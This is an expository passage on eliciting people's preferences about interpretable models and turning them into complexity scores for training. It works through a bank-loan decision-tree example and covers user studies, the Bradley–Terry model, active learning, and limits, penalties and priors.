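The comparison with Linda is imperfect, though, because the extra detail in her case is part of the claim whose probability people are judging, while in a rule it is part of the evidence. Suppose that 20 of the bank's borrowers missed a payment and 12 of them defaulted. Of those 20, 10 also had low incomes, and 8 of those 10 defaulted. The rule "missed a payment, so will default" is right 60% of the time, and adding low income as a condition raises that to 80%. Someone who prefers the longer rule without seeing the figures is making a reasonable guess, not a mistake in logic. The crowd workers could not have known that the researchers had matched most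 of the pairs for accuracy.

Some workers may have misread "and" in the rules, since "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not only people who belong to both. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues screened workers with test questions about rules whose conditions could not all be true at once. Among those who passed, the correlation between rule length and preference fell from 0.20 to −0.03 for cities, but only from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms. Misreading "and" might therefore explain the result for cities, but probably not all of the result for mushrooms. The screening also raised the share of workers who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

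Showing people how accurate a rule has been doesn't necessarily correct these impressions. In a third experiment, workers saw how many films each rule covered and what share of them it got right. One rule predicted that English-language films would get bad ratings, and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. A longer rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. The difference in accuracy is negligible, and the first figure is based on far more films. But workers favoured rules with higher percentages (a correlation of 0.24, up from zero when they saw no figures) and gave no weight to the number of films. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and get a higher share of them right, so a bank that shows its staff both figures may push them towards long rules based on little data.

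### Readers and their purposes

Much of the evidence on what people find interpretable comes from students. Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019), in *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, point out that Huysmans and colleagues, Allahyari and Lavesson, and Piltaver and colleagues (in an earlier test of their survey) all recruited students. Bibal and colleagues partly defend this, because students who have taken the same courses differ less from one another, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the model. But they also advise researchers to choose participants as similar as possible to the people who will do the real task.

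In the animal survey, data-mining experts and students did equally well when checking a statement against a tree. When they had to say what would put an animal in a different class, the experts were right 96% of the time and the students 83%. When they had to find the unusual property, the figures were 89% and 64%. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys of students alone could be biased. Conversely, a bank that tested its trees on its data scientists might approve a tree that its branch staff can use for routine decisions but not for advising rejected applicants.

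Expertise in reading trees and expertise in their subject may affect preferences differently. Practice with trees makes a large one easier to handle. Readers who know medicine or lending expect certain facts to appear, and a short tree may leave some of them out. The physicians in Lavrač's review had this subject expertise. A specialist in rheumatic diseases judged many of the trees that an algorithm had produced for early diagnosis to be "unnatural". Physicians also lost trust when a small change in the data caused the algorithm to rearrange the tree, a problem that nobody would notice from a single tree.

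What people want from an explanation also depends on what they will do with it. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a doctor may want an infection explained by the patient's medical condition, while the patient may want it explained by their own habits. A company that wants to understand its customers may prefer a full description of each group to the shortest rule that tells the groups apart. For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, extra detail can be a disadvantage. Lage and colleagues cite research on decision support for clinicians by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in which overly detailed explanations raised trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none at all, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust. The amount of detail clinicians prefer might therefore not be the safest.

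People with similar backgrounds also disagree. Piltaver and colleagues showed people two decision trees with nine leaves each, one with two branches at each question and the other with three. Among respondents, 42% saw little or no difference. The rest had stronger preferences but split evenly between the two trees, so an average rating would hide their disagreement.

### What to assume and what to ask

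A designer can make some choices without a survey. If people will apply the tree by hand, fewer leaves and shorter paths for common cases are sensible defaults when choosing between trees of the same form and about equal accuracy. Readers also benefit from a drawn tree instead of indented text, and from features with meaningful names. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents in the animal survey favoured the drawing by 2.31 points and the meaningful names by 1.54. The preference for the drawing may be somewhat inflated, because respondents had already answered dozens of questions using drawn trees. They also found negated statements harder to check than positive ones, and negation made more difference than extra leaves or depth. "Has missed a payment" is therefore a better question for the bank's tree than "has not paid every instalment on time".

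These defaults cover ease of use, and the designer has to ask users about the rest. The bank needs to know whether its staff will apply the tree, check its decisions or explain them to applicants, and which facts they expect to see in each case. If they want more facts than the prediction requires, the bank can keep the short tree and list supporting facts beside each prediction, such as other ways in which past defaulters differed from people who repaid. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts found rules more plausible when researchers added facts of this kind. The bank would have to make clear that the extra facts play no part in the prediction, or the staff would misunderstand how the tree works.

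The bank should also ask which facts belong together and in which direction each should count. People tend to trust rules more when the conditions are related. For example, they accept that a European capital of culture with many book publishers is a good place to live, but are less convinced if the second condition is about airlines founded there. Pazzani and colleagues found in 2001 that experts are also more willing to accept rules that respect the expected direction of each feature. The seven-node tree does not count missed payments in the expected direction, so the bank would have to correct it before asking anyone to choose between the two trees.

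## How can users be asked, and how do answers become a score?

After correcting the seven-node tree, the bank still has to find out how much its staff mind extra nodes and features. It can ask them in several ways, which differ in what they reveal, how much effort they take and how they can mislead.

| Method | What it reveals | Cost to the user | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or question list | What people want to know, and why | Up to an hour | People report the needs they remember, or guess at other people's |
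| Rating | How good one model seems | Seconds | A general impression affects every answer, and people use the scale differently |
| Ranking | An order over several models | Minutes, rising quickly with the length of the list | People have to order models that seem equal to them |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two models someone prefers | Seconds each, but usually dozens of them | Superficial differences can decide the answer, and both models may be bad |
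| Conjoint choice | How much each attribute counts against the others | A few minutes | The designer picks the attributes, and the situations are often hypothetical |
| Observed behaviour | What people do when nobody asks them | None | Habits and constraints look like preferences |

### Ways of asking

Interviews are most useful at the start, when the bank doesn't yet know what belongs in the score. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) prepared a list of questions that users might have about an AI system, such as why it made a prediction, what would have to change for it to make a different one, and what data it learned from. They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM for 45 to 60 minutes each. The designers first recalled as many user questions as they could, then went through the list. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the list's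 categories. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be of general use, and the remaining 24 led to five new kinds of question.

The interviews also uncovered reasons that a rating scale would have missed. For example, one designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted to know the cause of a delay because they could do nothing about the weather but could fix some smaller problems with a phone call. The study's weakness is that the designers were reporting other people's needs. Interviews also give the bank a list of things to measure but no weights for them. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns the list into a design procedure by matching each kind of question with techniques that can answer it.

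To get weights, the bank needs answers about particular models. It could ask for ratings or comparisons, but people seem to be better at comparing two things than at scoring one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers, who evaluated AI-written legal documents for 30 tasks. The researchers used different prompts to produce documents at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored some documents against a checklist of criteria and compared others in pairs. The ranking from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from the checklist scores. The comparisons also took less than half the time.

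A single comparison still matched the intended order only about 67% of the time, against 54% for the checklist scores, so the advantage came largely from combining many answers. A detailed legal checklist also differs from a five-point readability scale, but studies using simpler scores found a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings on several criteria. They agreed with each other more when comparing paintings than when scoring them in at least 14 of 15 combinations of criterion and type of painting. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons faster and more consistent for judging whether captions fit images.

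Every officer may prefer the seven-node tree and still find both trees unreadable. Comparisons alone would not show this, but the bank could find out by also asking for a few ratings.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of ten models implies an answer for all 45 pairs. But these answers aren't independent, and a person who has no preference between two of the models still has to put one above the other.

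Conjoint analysis, a market research method, varies several attributes of the options at once and infers from people's choices how much each attribute matters to them. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) applied it to explanations of online adverts and loan decisions, in two studies with 216 and 960 participants. For each topic, participants made six choices, each between two explanations. The explanations differed in format, in how specific their facts were, and in whether they listed three or six features.

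In nearly every condition, participants preferred six features to three. They wanted specific facts for loans but general categories, such as "sports websites", for adverts. When a loan was approved, they preferred a list of the reasons to a statement of what would have led to a rejection, but neither format was clearly more popular when a loan was refused. A bank that surveyed only successful applicants could therefore get the wrong weights for the people most likely to ask for an explanation.

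Participants answered as a fictional customer, so the preferences they reported partly reflect what they thought other people would want. They also never saw more than six features, so the studies can't show when a list becomes too long.

*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) suggests that conjoint analysis could also measure how people weigh accuracy against transparency. A survey in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) posed this trade-off more directly by having people choose between a readable rule and a more accurate black box.

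Observing behaviour requires no effort from users. The bank could record which tree each officer opens, but officers might open the seven-node tree only because it comes first in the menu. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would guess that they wanted a university early in the alphabet. But in a statistical model that includes both class size and alphabetical order, the choice supports both explanations equally.

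### From choices to weights

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a score should predict how likely each answer is. The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a positive strength *s*, and assumes that the odds of someone preferring A to B are *s*_A/*s*_B. Any positive number can be written as e^*u*, where *u* may be positive or negative. Writing the strengths in this way gives

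P/(1 − P) = e^(*u*_A − *u*_B),

where P is the probability that the person prefers A. Solving for P gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*_A − *u*_B))).

The number *u* is the option's utility. If two trees have equal utilities, each has a 50% chance of being the favourite. A tree whose utility is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose utility is higher by 3 has a 95% chance.

The bank also wants a score for trees that nobody has compared yet. It can get one by making utility a weighted sum of a tree's features. Here "feature" has two meanings, because the number of input features is itself one of the things the bank counts. Suppose that each node contributes −0.2 and each input feature −0.5:

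*u* = −0.2 × (nodes) − 0.5 × (input features).

The seven-node tree, with three input features, has a utility of −1.4 − 1.5 = −2.9. A five-node tree that combines four input features in two compound questions has a utility of −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0. The difference is only 0.1, so the model predicts that an officer will prefer the seven-node tree with a probability of 0.525. That probability is 0.83 against a tree with 15 nodes and three input features (utility −4.5), and 0.57 against the bank's two-feature tree with 11 nodes (utility −3.2).

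In practice, the bank would know the answers and not the weights. It would fit the weights by maximising

Σ log P(chosen tree preferred to rejected tree),

which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the trees. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do. Without one, the fit breaks down if the officers always choose the tree with fewer nodes, because a larger weight on nodes would always fit their answers slightly better.

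The size of the weights reflects how consistently people answer as well as what they prefer. If the bank doubled both weights, an input feature would still count as much as 2.5 nodes, but the predicted probability of 0.83 would rise to 0.96. Careless answers therefore produce smaller weights, even from people with strong views. Only the ratio of the weights matters for ranking models, but their size also matters when the score is combined with accuracy in one objective, and the bank would be unwise to take that size straight from the fit.

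A weighted sum also assumes that adding an eleventh node is as bad as adding a third. It can't represent someone who wants a moderate amount of detail unless the designer adds a term for this or, as Ramon and colleagues did, gives each level its own weight. For refused loans in their first study, explanations with six features had a weight of 0.46 and those with three had −0.46. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with average weights would choose the longer explanation about 72% of the time if everything else were equal. They also let the weights vary from person to person around an average, so their method could detect disagreement.

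Some researchers don't use a weighted sum. For example, ML-PIE, a system that collects feedback while it searches for formulas, uses a neural network to predict which formulas its user will find readable. This is more flexible than a weighted sum, but there is no single weight for each feature that people can inspect.

### Choosing the next question

Some questions reveal much more about the weights than others. Suppose the bank has narrowed the possibilities to two, so that an officer's weights are either those above (−0.2 per node and −0.5 per input feature) or −0.1 for both. The table shows how likely the officer is to prefer the first tree in each pair.

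| First tree | Second tree | With −0.2 and −0.5 | With −0.1 and −0.1 | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nodes, 3 features | 11 nodes, 2 features | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 7 nodes, 3 features | 5 nodes, 4 features | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.002 |
| 7 nodes, 3 features | 15 nodes, 3 features | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 11 nodes, 2 features | 11 nodes, 5 features | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.05 |

The bank most wants to compare its own two trees, but that comparison can't distinguish between the two sets of weights, no matter how many officers are asked, because both sets predict the same answer. The last of the four questions is the best because it varies the number of features while holding the number of nodes fixed.

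Active learning automates this choice. After each answer, it updates the probability of every set of weights and picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, this is

information = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(prediction),

where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) measures how uncertain an answer is. The averages give more weight to the more probable sets of weights. A question scores highly if the answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the weights. This rules out questions on which people would answer more or less at random, even though their answers are the hardest to predict.

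Settling which of the two sets is right would take one bit of information. The best question in the table yields 0.05 bits per answer, so the bank would need at least 20 answers. Active learning reduces the number of questions but can't remove the noise in the answers.

Adaptive questioning can also draw on other users' answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) presents a system that learns which preferences tend to occur together across many users, then uses each new answer to update its estimates of several preferences at once. If officers who dislike extra features also tend to dislike compound questions, the bank could learn about both from one comparison.

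People may overlook the difference that a question is meant to test. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied this with a simulated robot arm that carries a mug past a laptop and a person. Twelve participants compared ten pairs of movements for each task, and the system chose the pairs it expected to be most informative. In some conditions, it focused its questions on a feature that earlier training had covered poorly, such as the distance to the laptop. In some, it also told participants which feature to focus on. Both changes improved what the system learned, and the instructions made the questions easier to answer.

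But when simulated users considered only the named feature, learning was fast at first and then tended to stall or get worse, because their answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant also said they weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature. If the bank told its officers to look only at the number of input features, it would learn that they prefer fewer, but not how many extra nodes they would accept to avoid one more input feature.

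### Fitting weights to a ranking

*PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) starts from a ranking instead of separate comparisons. Its method chooses between post-hoc explanations of a neural network's predictions, but the same mathematics would work for the loan trees.

The method first produces a large set of if-then rules that match the network's predictions on the available data. For a new case, it collects every rule that applies to the case and gives the same prediction as the network. There may be dozens of these, so the user ranks only a few. The method then looks for weights that reproduce the user's ranking and uses them to rank all the rules. It scores a rule *r* by

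*U*(*r*) = Σ *wⱼ* + *w*_supp × support + *w*_conf × confirmation − *w*_comp × (conditions in *r*) / (maximum number of conditions),

where the sum runs over the input features that appear in the rule. Support is the share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions and have the predicted outcome. Confirmation is how much more common the conditions are among cases with that outcome than among the rest. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. A longer rule therefore loses points for its length but may gain more from mentioning something the user cares about.

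Suppose the user ranks the rules *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₕ, from best to worst. The method finds weights by solving

maximise ε, subject to *U*(*r*ₖ) ≥ *U*(*r*ₖ₊₁) + ε for every *k* from 1 to *h* − 1.

Every condition is a weighted sum, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Maximising ε, the smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking, gives the weights that separate the rules most clearly. If the largest possible ε isn't positive, no weights can reproduce the ranking without ties, so either the user made a mistake or the score leaves out something they care about.

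The linear programme can return the wrong weights, as the bank's trees show. Let *a* be the penalty per node and *b* the penalty per input feature, with *a* + *b* = 1. An officer with the weights from earlier, rescaled to add up to 1, has *a* = 0.29 and *b* = 0.71, and prefers the seven-node tree to the two-feature tree. The two-feature tree's penalty is larger by 4*a* − *b*, or 5*a* − 1, so any *a* above 0.2 reproduces the officer's answer. But this gap is largest at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the linear programme returns those weights. They imply that the officer doesn't care about features at all, when the officer actually minds a feature 2.5 times as much as a node.

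Greco and colleagues instead consider all the weights that fit. These weights form a region with flat sides, which they explore using a procedure called hit-and-run. It starts at a point inside the region, picks a random direction, jumps to a random point along that line within the region, and repeats. They collect 10,000 points and average them. For the single answer above, the region runs from *a* = 0.2 to *a* = 1, so the average is 0.6. This is still wrong, but it keeps some weight on features.

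A longer ranking helps both methods. If the officer ranks the five-node tree with compound questions between the other two, *a* must lie between 0.25 and 0.33. The linear programme then gives 0.27 and the average gives 0.29, both close to the true value.

In experiments on two datasets about customers leaving a company and one about home-equity credit, averaging usually recovered users' rankings slightly better than the linear programme did. The linear programme moved more unseen rules to the top. Greco and colleagues recommend asking users to rank 7 to 12 rules, as a compromise between accuracy and effort.

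However, all of these users were simulated. Each was given random weights, and the formula for *U* produced their rankings from those weights, so the rankings were always consistent and reflected only what the formula includes. Real officers would probably be less consistent and consider other factors too, so the recommended length is best treated as a minimum.

### Right rankings, wrong weights

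A worked example by Greco and colleagues shows that a ranking can be accurate even when the estimated weights are not. A neural network classified a tumour as benign, and there were 15 candidate rules to explain why. A simulated user ranked ten of them, and the linear programme estimated the user's weights from that ranking. The table shows the five largest true weights, along with confirmation.

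| Part of the score | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.157 | 0 |
| Uniformity of cell size | 0.153 | 0.227 |
| Normal nucleoli | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| Uniformity of cell shape | 0.118 | 0.143 |
| Support | 0.114 | 0 |
| Confirmation | 0.003 | 0.180 |

The largest true weight, on complexity, disappeared. Yet the top five rules were the right ones, with only the second and third swapped, and they included two rules that the user had not ranked. Across all 15 rules, the recovered and true rankings disagree on just 3 of 105 pairs, which gives a Kendall's τ of about 0.94. (Greco and colleagues state a value of 0.4095, but this doesn't fit the rankings they print.)

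Complexity could be dropped from the score without changing the order of the ten ranked rules because the rules barely differed in length. Twelve had three conditions and three had two. With a maximum of nine conditions, one extra condition lowered a rule's score by only 0.157/9, or about 0.017. The three short rules were at the bottom anyway because they used features the user cared little about.

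Support and confirmation are even harder to separate. Greco and colleagues say that confusing them isn't a problem because the two are often strongly correlated. In this example, each rule's confirmation is about 1.55 times its support, because no case that meets a rule's conditions has the opposite outcome. Confirmation then equals support divided by the share of cases with the predicted outcome. No ranking of these rules could therefore show which of the two the user cares about.

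The mistakes are harmless when choosing among the same 15 rules, but a search that optimises the score can exploit them. Suppose the bank used an algorithm to maximise the score with the weights from its single answer, which put all the weight on nodes and none on features. The algorithm could replace the seven-node tree with a five-node tree that combines six input features into two compound questions. With the officer's real weights, the new tree has a utility of −4.0 and the old one −2.9, so the officer would prefer the old tree about 75% of the time.

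The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned reward can have a low average error on the data used to fit it and still lead to very poor behaviour once a system optimises it. This happens mainly because optimisation takes the system into situations that were rare in the data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that optimising an imperfect reward often improves results up to a point and then makes them worse by the true standard, and it proposes a rule for stopping early. Interpretability scores are open to the same problem, though these results don't show how often they fail in this way. Predicting held-out answers is therefore too weak a test if the held-out models resemble the ones used for fitting.

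The bank can reduce the risk by showing officers trees that vary nodes and features separately, and by including trees as extreme as any the search could produce. It can also ask the officers to check the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a version of this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. A language model first identified ten dimensions that might matter, such as privacy or emotional depth. Participants then made 20 choices each. After each choice, some saw statements about what that choice suggested they liked, and could remove or change any that were wrong.

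Restricting the fit to these ten dimensions, rather than to ten random combinations of the underlying data, improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For dilemmas, removing wrong statements added another 4.5 points and changing them added 2.3. For films, changing statements added 2.6 points, but removing them had no reliable effect. Participants who could only remove statements about films still clearly preferred the resulting profile of their tastes. Asking an officer to approve a list of weights is therefore useful for catching obvious mistakes, but the officer's approval is weak evidence that the weights are right.

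### A test with real users

In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) tested learned scores on people. Their explanations show why a certain number must go in a Sudoku cell. Each explanation uses facts, which are cells already filled in, and constraints, which are rules such as not repeating a number in a row. The usual proxy for clarity is the total number of facts and constraints, with fewer assumed to be clearer. But in one of their examples, an explanation with eight facts and one constraint is easier to follow than one with four facts and three constraints, even though it has nine parts instead of seven.

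Their score is a weighted sum of 12 counts, such as the number of row constraints or of facts from the same block, and lower is better. An existing method, the Choice Perceptron, learns the weights from pairs of explanations. After each choice, it updates them by

new weights = old weights + η × (counts of rejected explanation − counts of chosen explanation),

where η sets the size of the step. For example, suppose there are only two counts, facts and constraints, and both weights start at 1. A user picks the explanation with eight facts and one constraint. With η = 0.2, the weight on facts falls by 0.8 to 0.2, and the weight on constraints rises by 0.4 to 1.4. The chosen explanation now scores 3 and the rejected one 5, whereas before the update they scored 9 and 7.

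The Choice Perceptron pairs the best explanation under the current weights with another that also scores well but has different part counts. The emphasis on difference fades quickly, so after a few rounds the second explanation is often a worse version of the first. If it has more of some parts and no fewer of the others, the user's answer is obvious and so reveals little about their preferences.

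Foschini and colleagues' method, MACHOP, requires the second explanation to be better on at least one count, so that the user faces a real trade-off. It also decides which counts should differ most, by giving each count *i* a priority of

*qᵢ* + 2√(log *Q* / *Nᵢ*).

*Q* is the number of pairs so far, *Nᵢ* is how many of them differed on count *i*, and *qᵢ* is the share of those in which the user chose the explanation with the lower count. The first term is larger for counts that seem to matter, and the second is larger for counts that few pairs have tested. Suppose that after 30 pairs, one count has differed in 20, and the user chose the lower value in 15 of those. Its priority is about 1.6. Another count has differed in only three pairs, and the user chose the lower value once. Its priority is about 2.5, so MACHOP gives it more emphasis in the next pair. Before updating the weights, MACHOP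 also divides each count by the larger of its two values in the pair, so that counts with large values don't dominate.

Thirty people trained both methods on Sudoku. After 10, 30 and 50 comparisons, they went through a new puzzle with 56 steps. At each step they chose between an explanation from the learned score and the smallest explanation, or said they had no preference.

| Comparisons so far | MACHOP preferred | Smallest preferred to MACHOP | Choice Perceptron preferred | Smallest preferred to Choice Perceptron |
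|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

After 30 comparisons, people preferred MACHOP's explanations to the smallest ones in 70.7% of cases, against 44.8% for the Choice Perceptron. Since both methods learned from the same people and used the same kind of score, the difference must come from how they chose the pairs and updated the weights. MACHOP improved little after that, while the Choice Perceptron got worse, perhaps because it kept presenting similar explanations. After 30 comparisons, individuals preferred MACHOP's explanation on anywhere from 30% to 91% of steps.

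This is better evidence than a simulation, because real people make mistakes and may care about things that none of the 12 counts capture. It doesn't show that MACHOP found the right weights, since nobody knows what they were. It also doesn't show that people understood the preferred explanations better, because the researchers asked only which explanation they would pick.

After 10 comparisons, both learned scores did worse than counting parts, so a bank that asked each officer only a few questions might do better to keep its node count. But asking enough questions need not take long. Participants judged around 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes, most of them for the evaluation. At that pace, an officer could answer 30 questions in three to seven minutes, although comparing two whole decision trees would probably take longer than comparing two Sudoku steps.

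## How does a score enter the training of a model?

The bank now has a score that predicts which trees its officers would rather use. To train a model with it, the bank must combine the score with the number of mistakes each tree makes. Let E(*M*) be the number of mistakes a model *M* makes on past loans, and let C(*M*) be its complexity, where lower is better. C can be a simple count of nodes, or it can be the utility fitted to the officers' answers with its sign reversed, which is 0.2 × (nodes) + 0.5 × (input features). There are four common ways to combine E and C.

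| Route | What the training procedure does | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Minimises E(*M*) subject to C(*M*) ≤ *k* | The limit *k*, in advance |
| Penalty | Minimises E(*M*) + λ × C(*M*) | The price λ, in advance |
| Prior | Maximises P(data given *M*) × P(*M*), where P(*M*) is higher for simpler models | The prior P(*M*), in advance |
| Second objective | Finds the Pareto front of E(*M*) and C(*M*) | Which model on the front to use, afterwards |

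### Limits

A limit suits users who know what they would refuse to use. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, worked with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a screening test for sleep apnea. The doctors wanted at most five features and false alarms for at most 20% of patients without the condition. They also required known risk factors to count in the right direction, so that hypertension could not lower a patient's score. Within these limits, the method searched 33 yes-or-no features for the whole-number points that caught the most cases among 1,922 patients. The resulting test predicts sleep apnea if a patient's points total more than 1.

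| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

On held-out patients, systems trained this way caught 61.4% of cases and raised false alarms for 20.9% of patients without the condition. The limit on false alarms applied only to the training data. Two standard methods also produced models that met all the requirements, but these caught only 29.3% and 44.2% of cases. For one of these methods, the researchers tried 975,000 combinations of settings, of which 1% met the requirements. A model with 30 features caught 66.0% of cases at about the same rate of false alarms, so meeting the doctors' requirements meant missing about five more cases in every 100.

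The doctors summarised the points as a rule. A man has a positive result if he is 60 or over, has hypertension, or has a body mass index of at least 30. A woman has a positive result if her body mass index is at least 40 and she also has hypertension or is 60 or over. This rule is wrong for some women. For example, a 65-year-old woman with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, a positive result, whatever her weight. The doctors misread the model even though it had only five lines and met every limit they had set.

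*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) extends the method to models that estimate a probability, and lists other requirements that users can impose. For example, users can require a model to include only one of two related features, or to include hypertension whenever it includes sex. Given enough computing time, the method can prove that no better model meets the requirements. Users can then attribute a poor model to requirements that are too strict rather than to a failed search.

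The bank would find it harder to put a limit on its fitted score. Comparisons between trees show only differences in utility, so "a complexity of at most 3" has no meaning by itself. The bank would first need a benchmark, such as a tree that the officers already find acceptable. Limits are also abrupt, so the doctors' limit would rule out a six-feature test even if it caught far more cases.

### Penalties

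A penalty allows a model to be more complex if the added complexity prevents enough mistakes, and the number λ sets how many are enough. In the objective that Heile and colleagues used to rank trees, an extra leaf had to prevent seven or eight errors. In the 2015 method, λ is the largest share of accuracy that the method will give up to remove a feature.

Users can influence training simply by giving features different penalties. Suppose the bank's officers would rather see income than a credit agency's risk index. If the bank sets the penalty for the index 0.02 higher than the penalty for income, the method will use the index in place of income only if this raises accuracy by at least two percentage points. Ustun and Rudin propose the same adjustment for features with missing data, so that a feature with many gaps has to improve accuracy more to be included.

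Neural networks are harder to penalise because they have no nodes that a person could follow. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, solve this by penalising the size of a tree that imitates the network:

1. Record the network's predictions on the training data.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions.
3. Compute the tree's mean path length, and add λ times this length to the network's loss.

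Networks learn by adjusting their weights in whichever direction lowers the loss, but fitting a tree gives no such direction. The researchers therefore train a small second network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it can guide training. They refit the second network as training proceeds because earlier examples become less relevant.

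They tested the method on medical records, including those of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. On the sepsis data, the new penalty gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than standard penalties on the size of the weights, among networks whose imitating trees had mean path lengths of 2 to 10. A clinician who read the trees thought the features used to predict who would need a ventilator were sensible. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of dying, which prompted ideas about what was missing from the data.

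However, the tree only imitates the network. Across 12 prediction tasks, the two agreed on 81% to 93% of test cases. Agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital, where a doctor who followed the tree would get a different answer from the network's for almost one patient in five.

A single small tree may also be a poor imitation of the whole network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) therefore adds a version that encourages the network to resemble a small tree within each of several contexts that people define in advance. A bank might use one tree for new customers and another for existing ones. Neither version uses people's answers, but a fitted score could replace path length as long as it can be computed from the tree.

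### Priors

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability of each model before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule then gives

P(*M* given data) ∝ P(data given *M*) × P(*M*).

Suppose the prior makes complex models less probable, according to

P(*M*) = e^(−λC(*M*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives

−log P(data given *M*) + λC(*M*) + log *Z*.

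Since log *Z* is the same for every model, the most probable model minimises the loss, −log P(data given *M*), plus λ times the complexity. The penalty is therefore the negative logarithm of the prior, apart from a constant. In their 2018 study, Lage and colleagues used a prior that favoured models people could simulate quickly.

This approach automatically sets how much accuracy must improve to justify another node, which isn't always an advantage. Suppose each of a tree's predictions has a 20% chance of being wrong. One more mistake multiplies the probability of the data by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, which adds log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the loss. With λ = 1 and the officers' weights, each node adds 0.2, so avoiding one mistake offsets about seven nodes. A tree that is one percentage point more accurate makes one fewer mistake on 100 past loans, but 100 fewer on 10,000 loans, which offsets about 700 nodes.

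It makes sense for evidence to outweigh a prior belief about borrowers. But the bank's prior expresses how hard a tree is to read, and a 700-node tree doesn't get easier to read as the bank collects more records. The bank should therefore add its penalty to the *share* of predictions that are wrong, as Ustun and Rudin do, so that the penalty per node carries the same weight however much data there is.

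### Second objectives

If nobody can say what λ should be, the bank could try many values and show its officers the resulting trees, but this can miss good trees entirely. Suppose the corrected seven-node tree still makes 20 mistakes on the 100 past loans, and the alternatives are a three-node tree with 22 mistakes and a 15-node tree with 14. All three are on the Pareto front, because each larger tree makes fewer mistakes. The table shows mistakes + λ × nodes, with the lowest total for each λ in bold.

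| Tree | Mistakes | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nodes | 22 | 23.2 | 23.8 | **24.1** | **25** |
| 7 nodes | 20 | 22.8 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 27 |
| 15 nodes | 14 | **20** | **23** | 24.5 | 29 |

No value of λ makes the seven-node tree win. It beats the three-node tree only if λ is below 0.5, and the 15-node tree only if λ is above 0.75. On a graph of mistakes against nodes, it lies above the straight line between the other two trees, and a weighted sum can never select such a point. Yet the officers might choose this tree if they find three nodes too crude and 15 too many to follow.

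Setting a limit of seven nodes produces this tree immediately. Nobody can know in advance which penalties would produce the full range of models, so Ustun and Rudin suggest solving the problem once for each possible number of features. They also keep a penalty on complexity, too small to affect accuracy, so that the method picks the simplest of several equally accurate models.

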